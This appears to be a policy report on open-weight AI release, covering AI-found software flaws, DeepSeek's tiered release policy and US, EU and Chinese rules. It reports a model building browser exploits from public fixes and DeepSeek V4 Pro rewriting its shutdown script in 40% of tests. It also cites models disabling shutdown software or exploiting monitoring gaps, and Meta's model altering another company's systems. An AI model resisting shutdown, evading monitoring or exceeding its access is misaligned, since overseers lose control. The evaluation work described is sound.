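Large software makers now fix flaws much faster than they used to. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, as saying that major companies now fix hundreds of flaws in one update. The team behind the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that runs most servers, fixed more than a thousand in a month.

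Many other flaws remain unfixed. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found in other people's software. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed the ledger in November 2026 and counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the total had a recorded fix. The true share could be higher, because some of the reports were presumably recent and the ledger may be slow to record repairs. But Project Glasswing had been running for about seven months by then, as long as the longest lag in AISI's July study. AI had made finding flaws much faster, but people still had to check each report, write a fix and test it.

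Attackers never exploit most flaws. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports VulnCheck's finding that the share attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. At that rate, attackers would exploit about 68 of the 4,866 unfixed flaws. But the number of recorded flaws passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the figure for all of 2025, so a steady share means the number exploited has roughly doubled too. The share could also rise, because it reflects a time when turning a flaw into a working attack took skill and weeks of effort.

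*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) studies the patch gap, the time between a fix appearing in a program's public code and reaching users. During that time, anyone who reads the fix can work out what was wrong and attack people who have not yet received it. To test how much of this work an open-weight model can now save, Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3 the fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet shipped, and up to 48 hours to find an attack.

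GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six browser versions released between 17 September and 26 October, building a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Compute cost about $1,000 per version, but the whole project, including setup, cost more than $100,000. For the most recent versions, the model also needed a second, unpublished flaw, which the researchers reported to Mozilla and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. No host's safeguards stopped the researchers. Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 had been spent.

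In this case the lag no longer protects anyone, because the open-weight model is already available. Each new fix starts another race with attackers, and defenders have about a day to get it to users. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship, then shipping them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week. A hospital that tests each update for a month before installing it will find it much harder to move this quickly.

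Evidence from real attacks arrived late in 2026 and is still thin. Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates in September, but nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. In early November, officials still saw no matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It attributed attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software that they combine with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to closed ones.

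The NCSC added that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that the tools gave them no new abilities. The marginal risk so far therefore seems to come from cheaper, faster and more persistent attacks. Organizations with good basic security can resist most of these, but many lack it. The NCSC did not separate open models from resold access, so its account does not show how much of the rise would have happened with closed models alone.

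### Whether wide access favors defenders

The companies that signed the July letter on open weights also argue that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Z.ai made a similar case for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report its view that advanced defensive tools should be available to small security teams and open-source software developers, not only to a few closed-model companies and their chosen partners.

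The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach involving OpenAI, and that Cisco has released open-weight models for finding flaws in code. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a defense that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. A good defense can protect millions of machines, as Delangue says, but only after someone has installed it on them.

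David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, agrees with Papadatos about the speed of adoption, arguing that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if its AI agent crashes the target's server, but a hospital that lets an agent change its own network risks shutting down a ward.

Dario Amodei replied to the letter for Anthropic on 27 July. The letter followed the release of Kimi K3 and reports that officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. Amodei agreed with much of it. He wrote that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good" and that Anthropic had never called for a ban on open weights. He thought that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would do little to prevent misuse, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to be the attackers.

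He disputed the letter's claims that open weights necessarily make it easier to develop safeguards and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely and wanted developers to test for it before release. He called for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and said the tests would have to be global and include China to work.

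Amodei's other two proposals, tighter controls on selling chips to China and action against large-scale distillation, would lengthen the lag. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's answers, and he wrote that it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier. A longer lag would give defenders more time to prepare and Anthropic more time to sell abilities that open models lack. The White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused the company of using safety to protect its business, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic's business interest, like the signers', is not evidence of who gains more from open weights.

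*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a better way to decide whether publishing AI research helps attackers or defenders more. Most of its reasoning also applies to releasing model weights. Publication helps attackers less if they would soon have gained the knowledge anyway or cannot use it. It helps defenders more if it sets many new people to work on a solution, and if a good solution exists and is easy to spread. Security researchers have long published software flaws because these conditions often hold for software. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume that the same conditions hold for AI.

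Security researchers usually report a flaw to the software's maker first and publish it later, often after about 90 days. If open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, defenders with access to the closed model have longer than that. But the 90-day period covers one flaw at a time, and a maintainer who gets hundreds of AI-written reports in a week cannot fix all the flaws in 90 days.

These conditions give a mixed answer for hacking. Most flaws have good fixes, and a browser maker can send one to hundreds of millions of people within days. Publishing a strong model probably helps such a company on balance, provided the company did not already have access to a comparable closed model. It probably harms organizations that run old software and have nobody to update it. Those organizations are the most likely to be hurt, and an average over both groups would hide this.

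### Biology and the case for resilience

Defenders look much worse off in biology. Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a pandemic-level virus into a weapon with widely available materials. Defending against it would take years even in the best case, he says, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American program that developed and delivered Covid-19 vaccines. Even if every laboratory had the attacker's model, defenders would still have to run clinical trials, manufacture vaccines and inject people.

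It is unclear whether models can already help that much. The laboratory trial of Hong and colleagues found no significant gain for novices, and nobody has measured the lag for biology as AISI did for hacking. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people without expertise who used frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The report covers models released up to October 2025, so if the biological lag is no longer than the 10 months at the top of the table, open-weight models had caught up with those models by August 2026. Much of the time defenders had before open models could help with written plans may therefore be over, and the remaining protection is the difficulty of the laboratory work.

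Narayanan and Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), argue that societies should put less effort into keeping AI away from bad actors and more into resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from attacks. They expect restrictions to become harder to enforce as more people can build capable models, and they point out that this protection fails as soon as one such model gets out. They also worry that restrictions concentrate power in the few organizations allowed to have the technology. They prefer defenses placed where attacks arrive, such as email filters, which stop fraudulent messages whether a person, a closed model or an open one wrote them.

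In the exposure example, restriction raises *L* and resilience lowers *R*. Changing either by a month reduces exposure by the same amount, but faster repair also protects against a state that has its own model or a thief who has stolen one. For software, resilience is therefore usually the better investment, and the patch-gap experiment shows where to start. Restriction's one practical advantage is that a handful of developers can delay a release, while resilience takes work by thousands of organizations.

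Resilience is just as desirable in biology but takes much longer to build. Screening DNA orders, improving ventilation in public buildings and preparing vaccine factories would all help, but each takes years to put in place. If such preparation cut the time to a working countermeasure from 24 months to 12, and open models caught up in 4 months, people would still be exposed for 8 months. Delaying release by a few months would not close that gap, so a developer would need good evidence that a model lacks the dangerous ability before publishing its weights.

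## Testing a model before its weights are published

A developer has to test a model to show that it lacks a dangerous ability, and developers designed most of their tests for closed models. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* that these tests fail to account for the risks specific to open-weight models. Writing for RAND, an American research institute, they propose four approaches, which they call proportional evaluation. They also reviewed how developers had tested 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. One family satisfied all four approaches, and most satisfied none.

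For most of these models, developers disclosed little about their testing. Some may have tested more than they disclosed, but a government or hospital deciding whether to trust a release has to rely on the information available to it.

### What a test of a closed service misses

Testing a closed model through its provider's service can understate the risks of releasing its weights, because the service includes filters that people who download the model don't get. In some tests in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), DeepSeek's V4 Pro had the chance to edit the script for shutting it down. It tried to rewrite the script in 40% of cases without the provider's filters and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI, It's Just Making Its Smartest Future Models* (2026).

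A closed service also limits how often somebody can try. Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task once in 50 attempts, and the developer bans a user after five. The user's chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 10%

With a downloaded copy, the same person can make 200 attempts, and the chance rises to

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

This assumes that the attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognize a success. The second assumption is reasonable for hacking, where an attack either works or fails. It is much weaker for biology, where testing a plan may take weeks in a laboratory. A 2% success rate can therefore be alarming for hacking but mean little for biology.

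Users can also retrain the model and connect it to tools. In OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding a web browser, and a test of the model as released would have missed both. Users can weaken safeguards without meaning to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Concordia AI wrote with the developer Z.ai and published in November 2026, cites research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's safeguards. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own letters could do this without noticing, so a developer should also test safeguards after routine fine-tuning.

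People will keep a downloaded model for years and run it with software that nobody has written yet, so testers cannot try that software in advance. A developer can leave a margin by publishing the weights only if the model falls short of the dangerous ability by more than users could plausibly add later. The framework recommends this because a closed model's safeguards reduce some of the risk that the public would face from an open-weight model. For example, a developer might release a closed model that scores 60 points on a test of dangerous skills but withhold an open-weight model that scores 45.

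A lower limit will also hold back some models that would have done no harm. To limit how many, the framework covers only models that approach or match the frontier in a risky field, which excludes almost everything people download from Hugging Face.

### How DeepSeek sorts its models

DeepSeek's December 2026 policy shows how a developer might use such tests to decide whether to release a model. It requires separate approvals for offering a model on the company's own service and for publishing its weights, so a model that DeepSeek clears for its website does not automatically qualify for download.

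The policy covers four risks: large-scale cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The weapons risk includes help with designing, obtaining or spreading them. Harmful manipulation means persuading or deceiving large numbers of people, or swaying somebody who makes important decisions. Loss of control means that an AI system drifts from its goals and escapes human direction, for instance by copying or improving itself.

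In each area, evaluators must establish what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, explains that DeepSeek separates ability from tendency because a model that can deceive people but does not tend to poses a different problem from one that can and does. Before DeepSeek publishes any model, it tests the model without the safeguards of its service.

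It then compares the model with both the strongest models anyone can download and leading closed models available through an API. The result is a tier for each area.

| Tier | Position in that area of risk | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, below the leading closed models | A red-line analysis, safeguards, consideration of staged release, and approval by an ethics committee |
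| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | A red-line analysis that shows a safety margin, with an internal record of it, and the committee's approval |

A red-line analysis examines how close the model comes to an outcome that DeepSeek regards as unacceptable. The company takes its red lines from *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0*, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. 观察者网 reports that there are five kinds of red line across the four areas, and that analysts consider where people will run the model, who might misuse it, and which ability would make the harm possible.

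For each harm it identifies, DeepSeek records the severity, likelihood and uncertainty. According to 智东西's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), it must also record the model's marginal and cumulative contributions to the risk. The cumulative figure could help show whether many small increases in risk add up to a large one, provided DeepSeek includes other developers' releases in it.

If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous ability, as 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026) reports. Alibaba and Tencent have recently said they will reduce the hacking abilities of their advanced models. It is unclear whether they can do this without making the models worse at ordinary programming, for the same reasons that it is hard to filter hacking out of training data.

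### An invented model in two tiers

Suppose DeepSeek has trained a model, M. It is mediocre at biology but excellent at hacking, because the company trained it heavily on software. For simplicity, each area has one test scored out of 100, and a higher score means more dangerous ability.

| Area | Strongest open-weight model | Leading closed model | M | M's tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 45 | 70 | 74 | L3 |
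| Chemical and biological | 61 | 72 | 52 | L1 |
| Manipulation | 58 | 66 | 50 | L1 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 55 | 24 | L1 |
| Average | 51 | 66 | 50 | |

If DeepSeek used the average, M would score one point below the strongest open-weight model, and the company could publish it under the ordinary procedure. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) notes that DeepSeek instead sets the tier separately for each area. M's hacking score alone therefore puts the whole release under the L3 conditions. This is one of the best features of the policy, since being bad at virology does not make M less useful for breaking into a network.

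DeepSeek could still offer M on its own service, with filters, if M passed the separate approval for that channel. To publish the weights, the company would need a red-line analysis for hacking. Suppose the red line is completing a 40-step attack on a well-defended company network without human help. In the first test without filters, M stops at step 22, which leaves a margin of 18 steps. DeepSeek's engineers then fine-tune M on hacking exercises and write better software to direct it, and M reaches step 33, which reduces the margin to seven steps.

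The committee has to decide whether seven steps are enough, and it can't tell from the number alone. The last seven steps might be much harder than the others, or M might be failing at one obstacle that a clever user could solve for it. A cautious committee would probably withhold the weights, but a committee that had seen only the first test might well have approved their release. The policy's protection therefore depends heavily on how hard DeepSeek tries to make the model dangerous when testing it.

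If the committee refused, small security teams could use M only through DeepSeek. The company would choose which teams got M's hacking skills and could end their access at any time. DeepSeek could instead publish a version with weaker hacking skills, but that wouldn't help defenders who wanted the full skills.

### Judgment in place of fixed limits

DeepSeek has not set a number of steps or points at which it must withhold a model. According to ChinaTechNews, the company relies on expert judgment instead. This has advantages, because a fixed score goes out of date when the test becomes too easy, and a developer can train a model to finish just below it. Experts can also consider an odd result that a formula would leave out.

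Two honest experts can reach different answers, and an expert under pressure to approve a release can reach the convenient one. For example, the level assigned to Z.ai's GLM-5.3 could depend on the choice of test. It beat Claude Fable 5 on a public test, which would point towards L3, but it lagged on Barry's broader index, which would point to L2. Evaluators who preferred the index could treat the model as L2 without falsifying anything.

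A developer could still rely on judgment but commit to more of its decision process in advance. Before testing M, DeepSeek could write down which tests it would use, how much effort it would put into fine-tuning, and which results would rule out publication. Experts could still overrule those criteria, but they would have to explain why. This would make it much harder to choose tests after seeing their results, without requiring a permanent limit.

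Another difficulty is that the reference groups change as new models come out. Suppose that in March a closed model scores 80 in hacking, so that M's 74 puts it in L2 instead of L3. In May, another developer publishes an open-weight model that scores 78, and M falls to L1. DeepSeek could then publish M without a red-line analysis or the committee's approval, although M is as capable as it was in February.

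This is defensible in terms of marginal risk, since attackers could already download the other model. But it means the tiers offer no protection once another developer has crossed a red line. A simple fix would be to require the red-line analysis for any model above a fixed level of ability, whatever its tier, even if the model turned out to add nothing new.

The upper reference group also depends on which models American companies choose to sell. It includes only closed models that outsiders can use through an API, so models that Anthropic and OpenAI keep for internal use do not count. If those companies stopped releasing their best models, the bar for L3, the strictest tier, would stop rising. DeepSeek's next models would then reach L3 sooner, making the Chinese policy stricter in practice. That might be prudent, because defenders outside the companies would not have had a comparable model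 to prepare with.

### Approval by an internal committee

DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* lists the teams they come from: management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations. If each team supplied one member, the security team would have one seat in seven, the same as the people who built the model and the people who sell it. DeepSeek may invite outside experts when it thinks they are necessary, but is not required to.

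DeepSeek requires the staff who evaluate a model to be organizationally independent of the staff who manage its release. This protects the test results more than the release decision, because the committee can receive an accurate report of a model's risks and still approve it. Liu, the reporter at Yicai, questions whether a company will keep commitments it sets for itself when they conflict with its commercial interests. The conflict will be sharpest at L3, because a model that equals the best closed ones would bring DeepSeek more users and prestige than any other release, yet the committee is supposed to examine that model most strictly.

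Closed-model companies also commonly use internal approval, and their committees have the same conflict of interest. But these companies can quickly reverse a bad decision, so the case for putting outsiders on the committee is stronger at DeepSeek.

DeepSeek plans to publish something about each decision. A model card, the document that accompanies a release, must name the areas of risk that evaluators examined, summarize the results, including any from outside evaluators, and give the reasons for publication. The company has not promised to publish the full analysis of the safety margin for its most capable models, so someone who read only the model card would learn that DeepSeek thought the margin was sufficient but could not check it. DeepSeek has a fair reason to keep some of the analysis private, since an account of how engineers moved M from step 22 to step 33 would help an attacker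 do the same. It could show the analysis in confidence to a testing body that has no stake in the release.

There is also some doubt about whether the policy is in force, because DeepSeek removed the document from its website within a day of posting it. The company could presumably change its rules just as quickly.

### What Concordia found in V4 Pro

DeepSeek had already paid for one outside evaluation. It released V4 Pro 0813, an open-weight model, on 13 August 2026, and Concordia AI published an assessment of it on 25 November. Concordia says it designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results, and that DeepSeek did not review, revise or veto the findings. It also says the two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. These are sensible protections for a commissioned study, and the unflattering result about the shutdown script suggests they worked.

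The evaluation covered five areas, because Concordia treated biological and chemical risks separately. Faisal (2026), in *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script in 40% of Safety*, reports that the testing was black-box, meaning that the evaluators worked only with the model's inputs and outputs. Such a test can show how the model behaves without filters, but not what it would do after an attacker had retrained the weights, which is a serious omission for an open-weight model.

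Techkoll's *Deepseek lät externt bolag testa om flaggskeppet V4 Pro kan undkomma mänsklig* (2026) reports that Concordia judged V4 Pro's dangerous abilities to be below those of the leading closed and open models in all five areas, and found the August version considerably safer than the April version. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) describes the protections as fragile against attempts to get around them, especially in cybersecurity. Crónica Viva's *DeepSeek pagó una evaluación externa para saber si su V4 Pro escapa* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that technically skilled users could bypass the improvements.

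The 40% figure comes from scripted tests that gave the model an opportunity to interfere with its own shutdown, and the researchers stress that they did not observe the behavior in ordinary use. Concordia also found that V4 Pro had only a limited ability to copy itself or deceive people, which makes its resistance to shutdown much less dangerous than it would be in a more capable model. The result was not a complete surprise, since AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported in October that a Chinese AI-safety group had found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks.

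If V4 Pro is less capable than the strongest open-weight models in every area, it is L1 in every area under DeepSeek's new policy, and DeepSeek could publish it without the committee's approval. Evaluators might still object to the shutdown result, because the ordinary assessment covers tendencies. But DeepSeek sets the tiers mainly by comparing abilities, and a bad tendency does not by itself move a model into a higher tier. It would be better if a shutdown result like 40% triggered a review by the committee regardless of the tier.

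Concordia published its assessment 104 days after V4 Pro became available, and this delay was a bigger problem than the method. DeepSeek can use the findings to improve the next version, and people who run the current one can add filters, but no result could have stopped the release. An outside evaluation protects the public from an open-weight model mainly if it comes before the weights are published, when the developer has the least time to spare.

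### How the November framework differs

DeepSeek's policy and the framework by Concordia AI and Z.ai list nearly the same benefits of open weights, in the same order, and both take their red lines from Framework 2.0. The shared red lines could make it easier to compare how different Chinese developers judge their models. They also give Concordia an unusually large role, since it helped write them, co-wrote the guidance for open-weight developers and evaluated DeepSeek's flagship model. Even if Concordia did all three well, a second evaluator with different assumptions would be more likely to notice a danger that Concordia's framework overlooks.

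The November framework includes how well society could withstand the harm, a factor missing from DeepSeek's three-part red-line analysis. If browser makers and banks have already spent four months using an equally strong closed model to repair their software, publishing M's weights is less dangerous than if they have only just learned of the ability, even though M's test scores are the same in both cases. But society's resilience is harder to measure than a model's skill, and a developer in a hurry could easily overestimate it.

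The framework also has yellow lines, early warnings that come before the red lines and call for stronger safety measures. They do not depend on which other models are available, so a model like M could still trigger one after its tier had dropped to L1.

DeepSeek's tests before release cover loss of control, which the framework leaves out of its list of risks. The framework cites no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes this risk worse than offering the model through a closed service, and plans to add it if such evidence appears. Concordia's own result for V4 Pro may be a small piece of that evidence. The service's filters reduced the attempts to rewrite the shutdown script from 40% to 12%, and a person who downloads the model does not get those filters. This falls well short of showing that open release makes a real loss of control more likely, but it is enough reason to test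 for the risk before release.

### Releasing in stages

DeepSeek requires evaluators to consider staged release at L2, but not to use it. For M, the stages might be as follows:

1. DeepSeek offers M on its own service, with filters.
2. Selected outsiders retrain M and test it without filters, on machines that DeepSeek controls.
3. Selected security teams receive copies of the weights.
4. DeepSeek publishes the weights.

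The first stage is the easiest to arrange, but it provides the weakest evidence about the effects of publication, because customers see only the filtered model. It can still reveal unexpected uses and common ways around the safeguards. The second stage is much more informative, since the outsiders can do most of what an attacker would do and DeepSeek can still stop the release. The third stage is already hard to reverse, and a leak from any one of the security teams would turn it into the fourth.

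A model that passes the second stage may still succeed at a harmful task on rare occasions. If testers make *n* independent attempts at the task and none succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 3,000 failed attempts, this upper limit is 0.1%. At that rate, users with their own copies would get about 1,000 successes from a million attempts. To bring the limit down to one in a million, testers would need about three million attempts, all of them failures. For catastrophic harms, a developer therefore cannot rely on counting failures alone and has to understand why the model fails, for example because it lacks a piece of knowledge that would be hard to supply.

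Staged release also gives the developer power over everyone waiting for the weights. DeepSeek would choose the security teams for the second and third stages, and its choices could favor its customers, its partners or its government's allies. It could reduce this problem by publishing its selection criteria and setting a date on which it must either release the weights or explain which test result prevents release. Without such a date, a company could leave a model at the first stage indefinitely and sell access to it.

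## What national rules require of open releases

Developers can change their own release policies. Governments could make such policies binding, but neither the United States, the European Union nor China requires a frontier model to pass an outside test before its developer publishes the weights. Their rules otherwise differ a good deal.

| | United States (federal) | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
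| Who tests | Government agencies, if the developer agrees | The developer | Nobody, under the draft export rules; the developer registers the export |
| What triggers the duty | Strong hacking ability | Systemic risk, which the law presumes above a certain amount of training compute | Size, training compute, world-leading ability, sensitive data or sensitive use |
| Treatment of open weights | Reportedly outside the review | Fewer duties, unless the model poses systemic risk | Near-automatic licence |
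| Power to stop a release | None under the review | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Officials can refuse a licence or apply pressure informally |
| Foreign models | Apparently not reviewed | Same duties if the developer offers the model in the EU | Outside the export rules |

### The American review

President Trump set up the federal review on 2 June 2026 by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, determines how strong a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation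 While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*.

Developers choose whether to take part. A participating developer gives the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together (Taft, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*). The agencies had to design this arrangement by 1 August (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*).

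Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that the order rules out any mandatory licence or clearance. Some officials had earlier compared the planned review to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* reports that Trump cancelled a signing event in May because he disliked the earlier text and did not want to endanger the American lead over China.

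Whether the review covers a model depends only on the model's hacking ability. The review would not cover a model that was excellent at virology but mediocre at hacking, even though biology is the field where defenders need the most time.

### The exclusion of open weights

Reporters learned in early August that the US review of frontier models would leave out open-weight models. Hess (2026) wrote in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the exemption applied to models made by American companies, and that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. MacCarthy (2026) reads the exclusion as covering Chinese models too in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*. Chinese developers may also fall outside the review because nobody invited them, since PBS describes the order as a collaboration with companies based in the United States.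 Either way, Americans can apparently download both Amazon's Ergo and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro without any federal review of the weights.

MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association. They wanted to prevent restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, which some officials had suggested as retaliation for alleged distillation of American ones. MacCarthy agrees that a general ban would be a terrible idea, but he thinks the campaign went too far, because a government can test a model without banning it.

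Supporters of the exclusion can point out that open-weight models let small companies compete. A review would take time and staff that those companies can spare less easily than a large developer can. This is a fair objection to reviewing every model, but a much weaker one to reviewing only the few that cross a high threshold, since nearly all the models people download are far smaller.

They can also argue that testing safeguards is pointless if users can remove them within minutes. MacCarthy describes a test in which Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI asked a Chinese open-weight model with its refusals removed how to make poliovirus and start a pandemic, and the model answered. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards, by fine-tuning the model or distilling it into another one. But MacCarthy overlooks the main difference, which is that the developer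 of a closed model can shut the account of anyone who does this.

The federal tests would suit an open-weight model well, because they measure hacking ability and the government can test a model with its safeguards off. The 30 days before release also matter more for such a model, because its weights can't be recalled after release, whereas the government can still ask a closed developer to restrict its service.

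Meta's case shows how odd the exclusion can be. During a security test, its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside tester's configuration error and altered another company's systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August, about four weeks after putting the model on sale, and was planning to publish the weights of its successor, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported rules, publishing the weights would exempt the successor from review, even though more people could obtain it. This gives a developer worried about failing the review a small incentive to publish, though the income from a closed model would usually outweigh it.

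MacCarthy considers the review voluntary in name only, since the government could threaten an uncooperative company with export controls. The June order against Anthropic makes this plausible. The exclusion therefore also protects open-weight developers from officials who would see their models early and help choose their first customers. That protection matters to anyone worried about concentrated power, but the government could provide most of it by publishing the review's criteria and limits.

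Two US state laws require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Neither has a general exemption for open weights, and California's definition of deployment includes letting others copy or modify a model. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they cover Amazon and Meta but probably not a start-up such as Reflection. Neither law requires developers to get the state's permission before releasing a model.

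### The European exemption and its limit

The European Union's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, has the most detailed rules on open models. Article 53 normally requires the developer of a general-purpose model to do four things:

- write technical documentation for the regulator;
- give companies that build on the model the information they need;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the training data.

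Under the EU AI Act, a developer does not have to provide technical documentation or information for other companies if it releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes the weights, along with information about the model's architecture and use. The licence has to let anyone use, change and pass on the model. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it bans commercial use or limits the number of users. The recent Chinese licences that make large commercial users negotiate separately would probably fail for the same reason.

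The exemption does not cover models that pose systemic risk, which the Act ties to abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such abilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, as many of today's largest open-weight models probably did. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below this threshold.

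Article 55 then requires the developer to evaluate the model, including by testing it with attacks that a misuser might try, to reduce the systemic risks it finds, to report serious incidents and to protect the model against theft. The developer of an open-weight model has the same duties as Anthropic or OpenAI, but two of them suit open release poorly. Protecting the weights against theft serves no purpose once anyone can download them, and a developer that cannot see how people use its model will learn of most incidents from press reports.

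The Act's drafters saw part of this problem and required developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the compute condition, or of learning that they will. Recital 112 says this early notice is especially important for planned open-source releases, because complying may be harder after publication. But the developer does not have to wait for the Commission's reply. It tests its own model, judges the result and publishes, much as DeepSeek's policy provides.

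The Commission can run its own evaluation and, under Article 93, ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers work well against a closed service, which a developer can switch off for European customers, but against an open-weight model they are useful mostly as a threat before the weights are published.

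The Act applies to any developer that places a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. A foreign developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk must also appoint a representative in the EU. Some developers have tried to avoid the Act through their licences. Meta's terms for Llama 4 (2025) denied rights to people and companies based in the EU, though a European could still use a copy posted by someone else. Such a clause would deter law-abiding users such as hospitals, but not criminals.

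### China between openness and control

Chinese policy matters most for open weights because Chinese developers publish the strongest open-weight models. In a speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, President Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, concludes that Beijing wants both openness and control and has not yet decided how to balance them. Webster therefore disagrees with the many observers who took the speech as a promise that the releases would continue. The second of Xi's four points, right after openness, was to ensure that AI stays secure and controllable. The phrase about openness also goes back to a 2017 government plan, written before large language models existed.

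At a meeting convened in May by the intellectual property court of China's Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers of control. Frontier models would fall in the middle tier, which would require a security assessment and export controls. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants an outright ban on publishing weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find security flaws, the Jamestown Foundation reports.

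China's commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on their most advanced models, and raised the idea of treating leaks of AI technology as a national security offence. In Shen (2026), *China weighs open-weight AI’s security risks against national tech innovation strategy*, Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego predicted that China might come to see models like Mythos as too dangerous to release, especially openly.

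On 16 October, China's ministries of commerce and of science and technology proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The public had until 15 November to comment. Companies may not export prohibited technologies and need a licence to export restricted ones.

| Proposed treatment | AI technologies |
|---|---|
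| Prohibited | Models trained on the state's "core data"; high-performing agents built mainly for defense, critical infrastructure or core government work; technology for generating and mutating malicious code |
| Restricted | Models trained on "important data"; very large or world-leading models; technology for finding software flaws |
| Outside the controls | Technology that is already public; access through an API, app or website |

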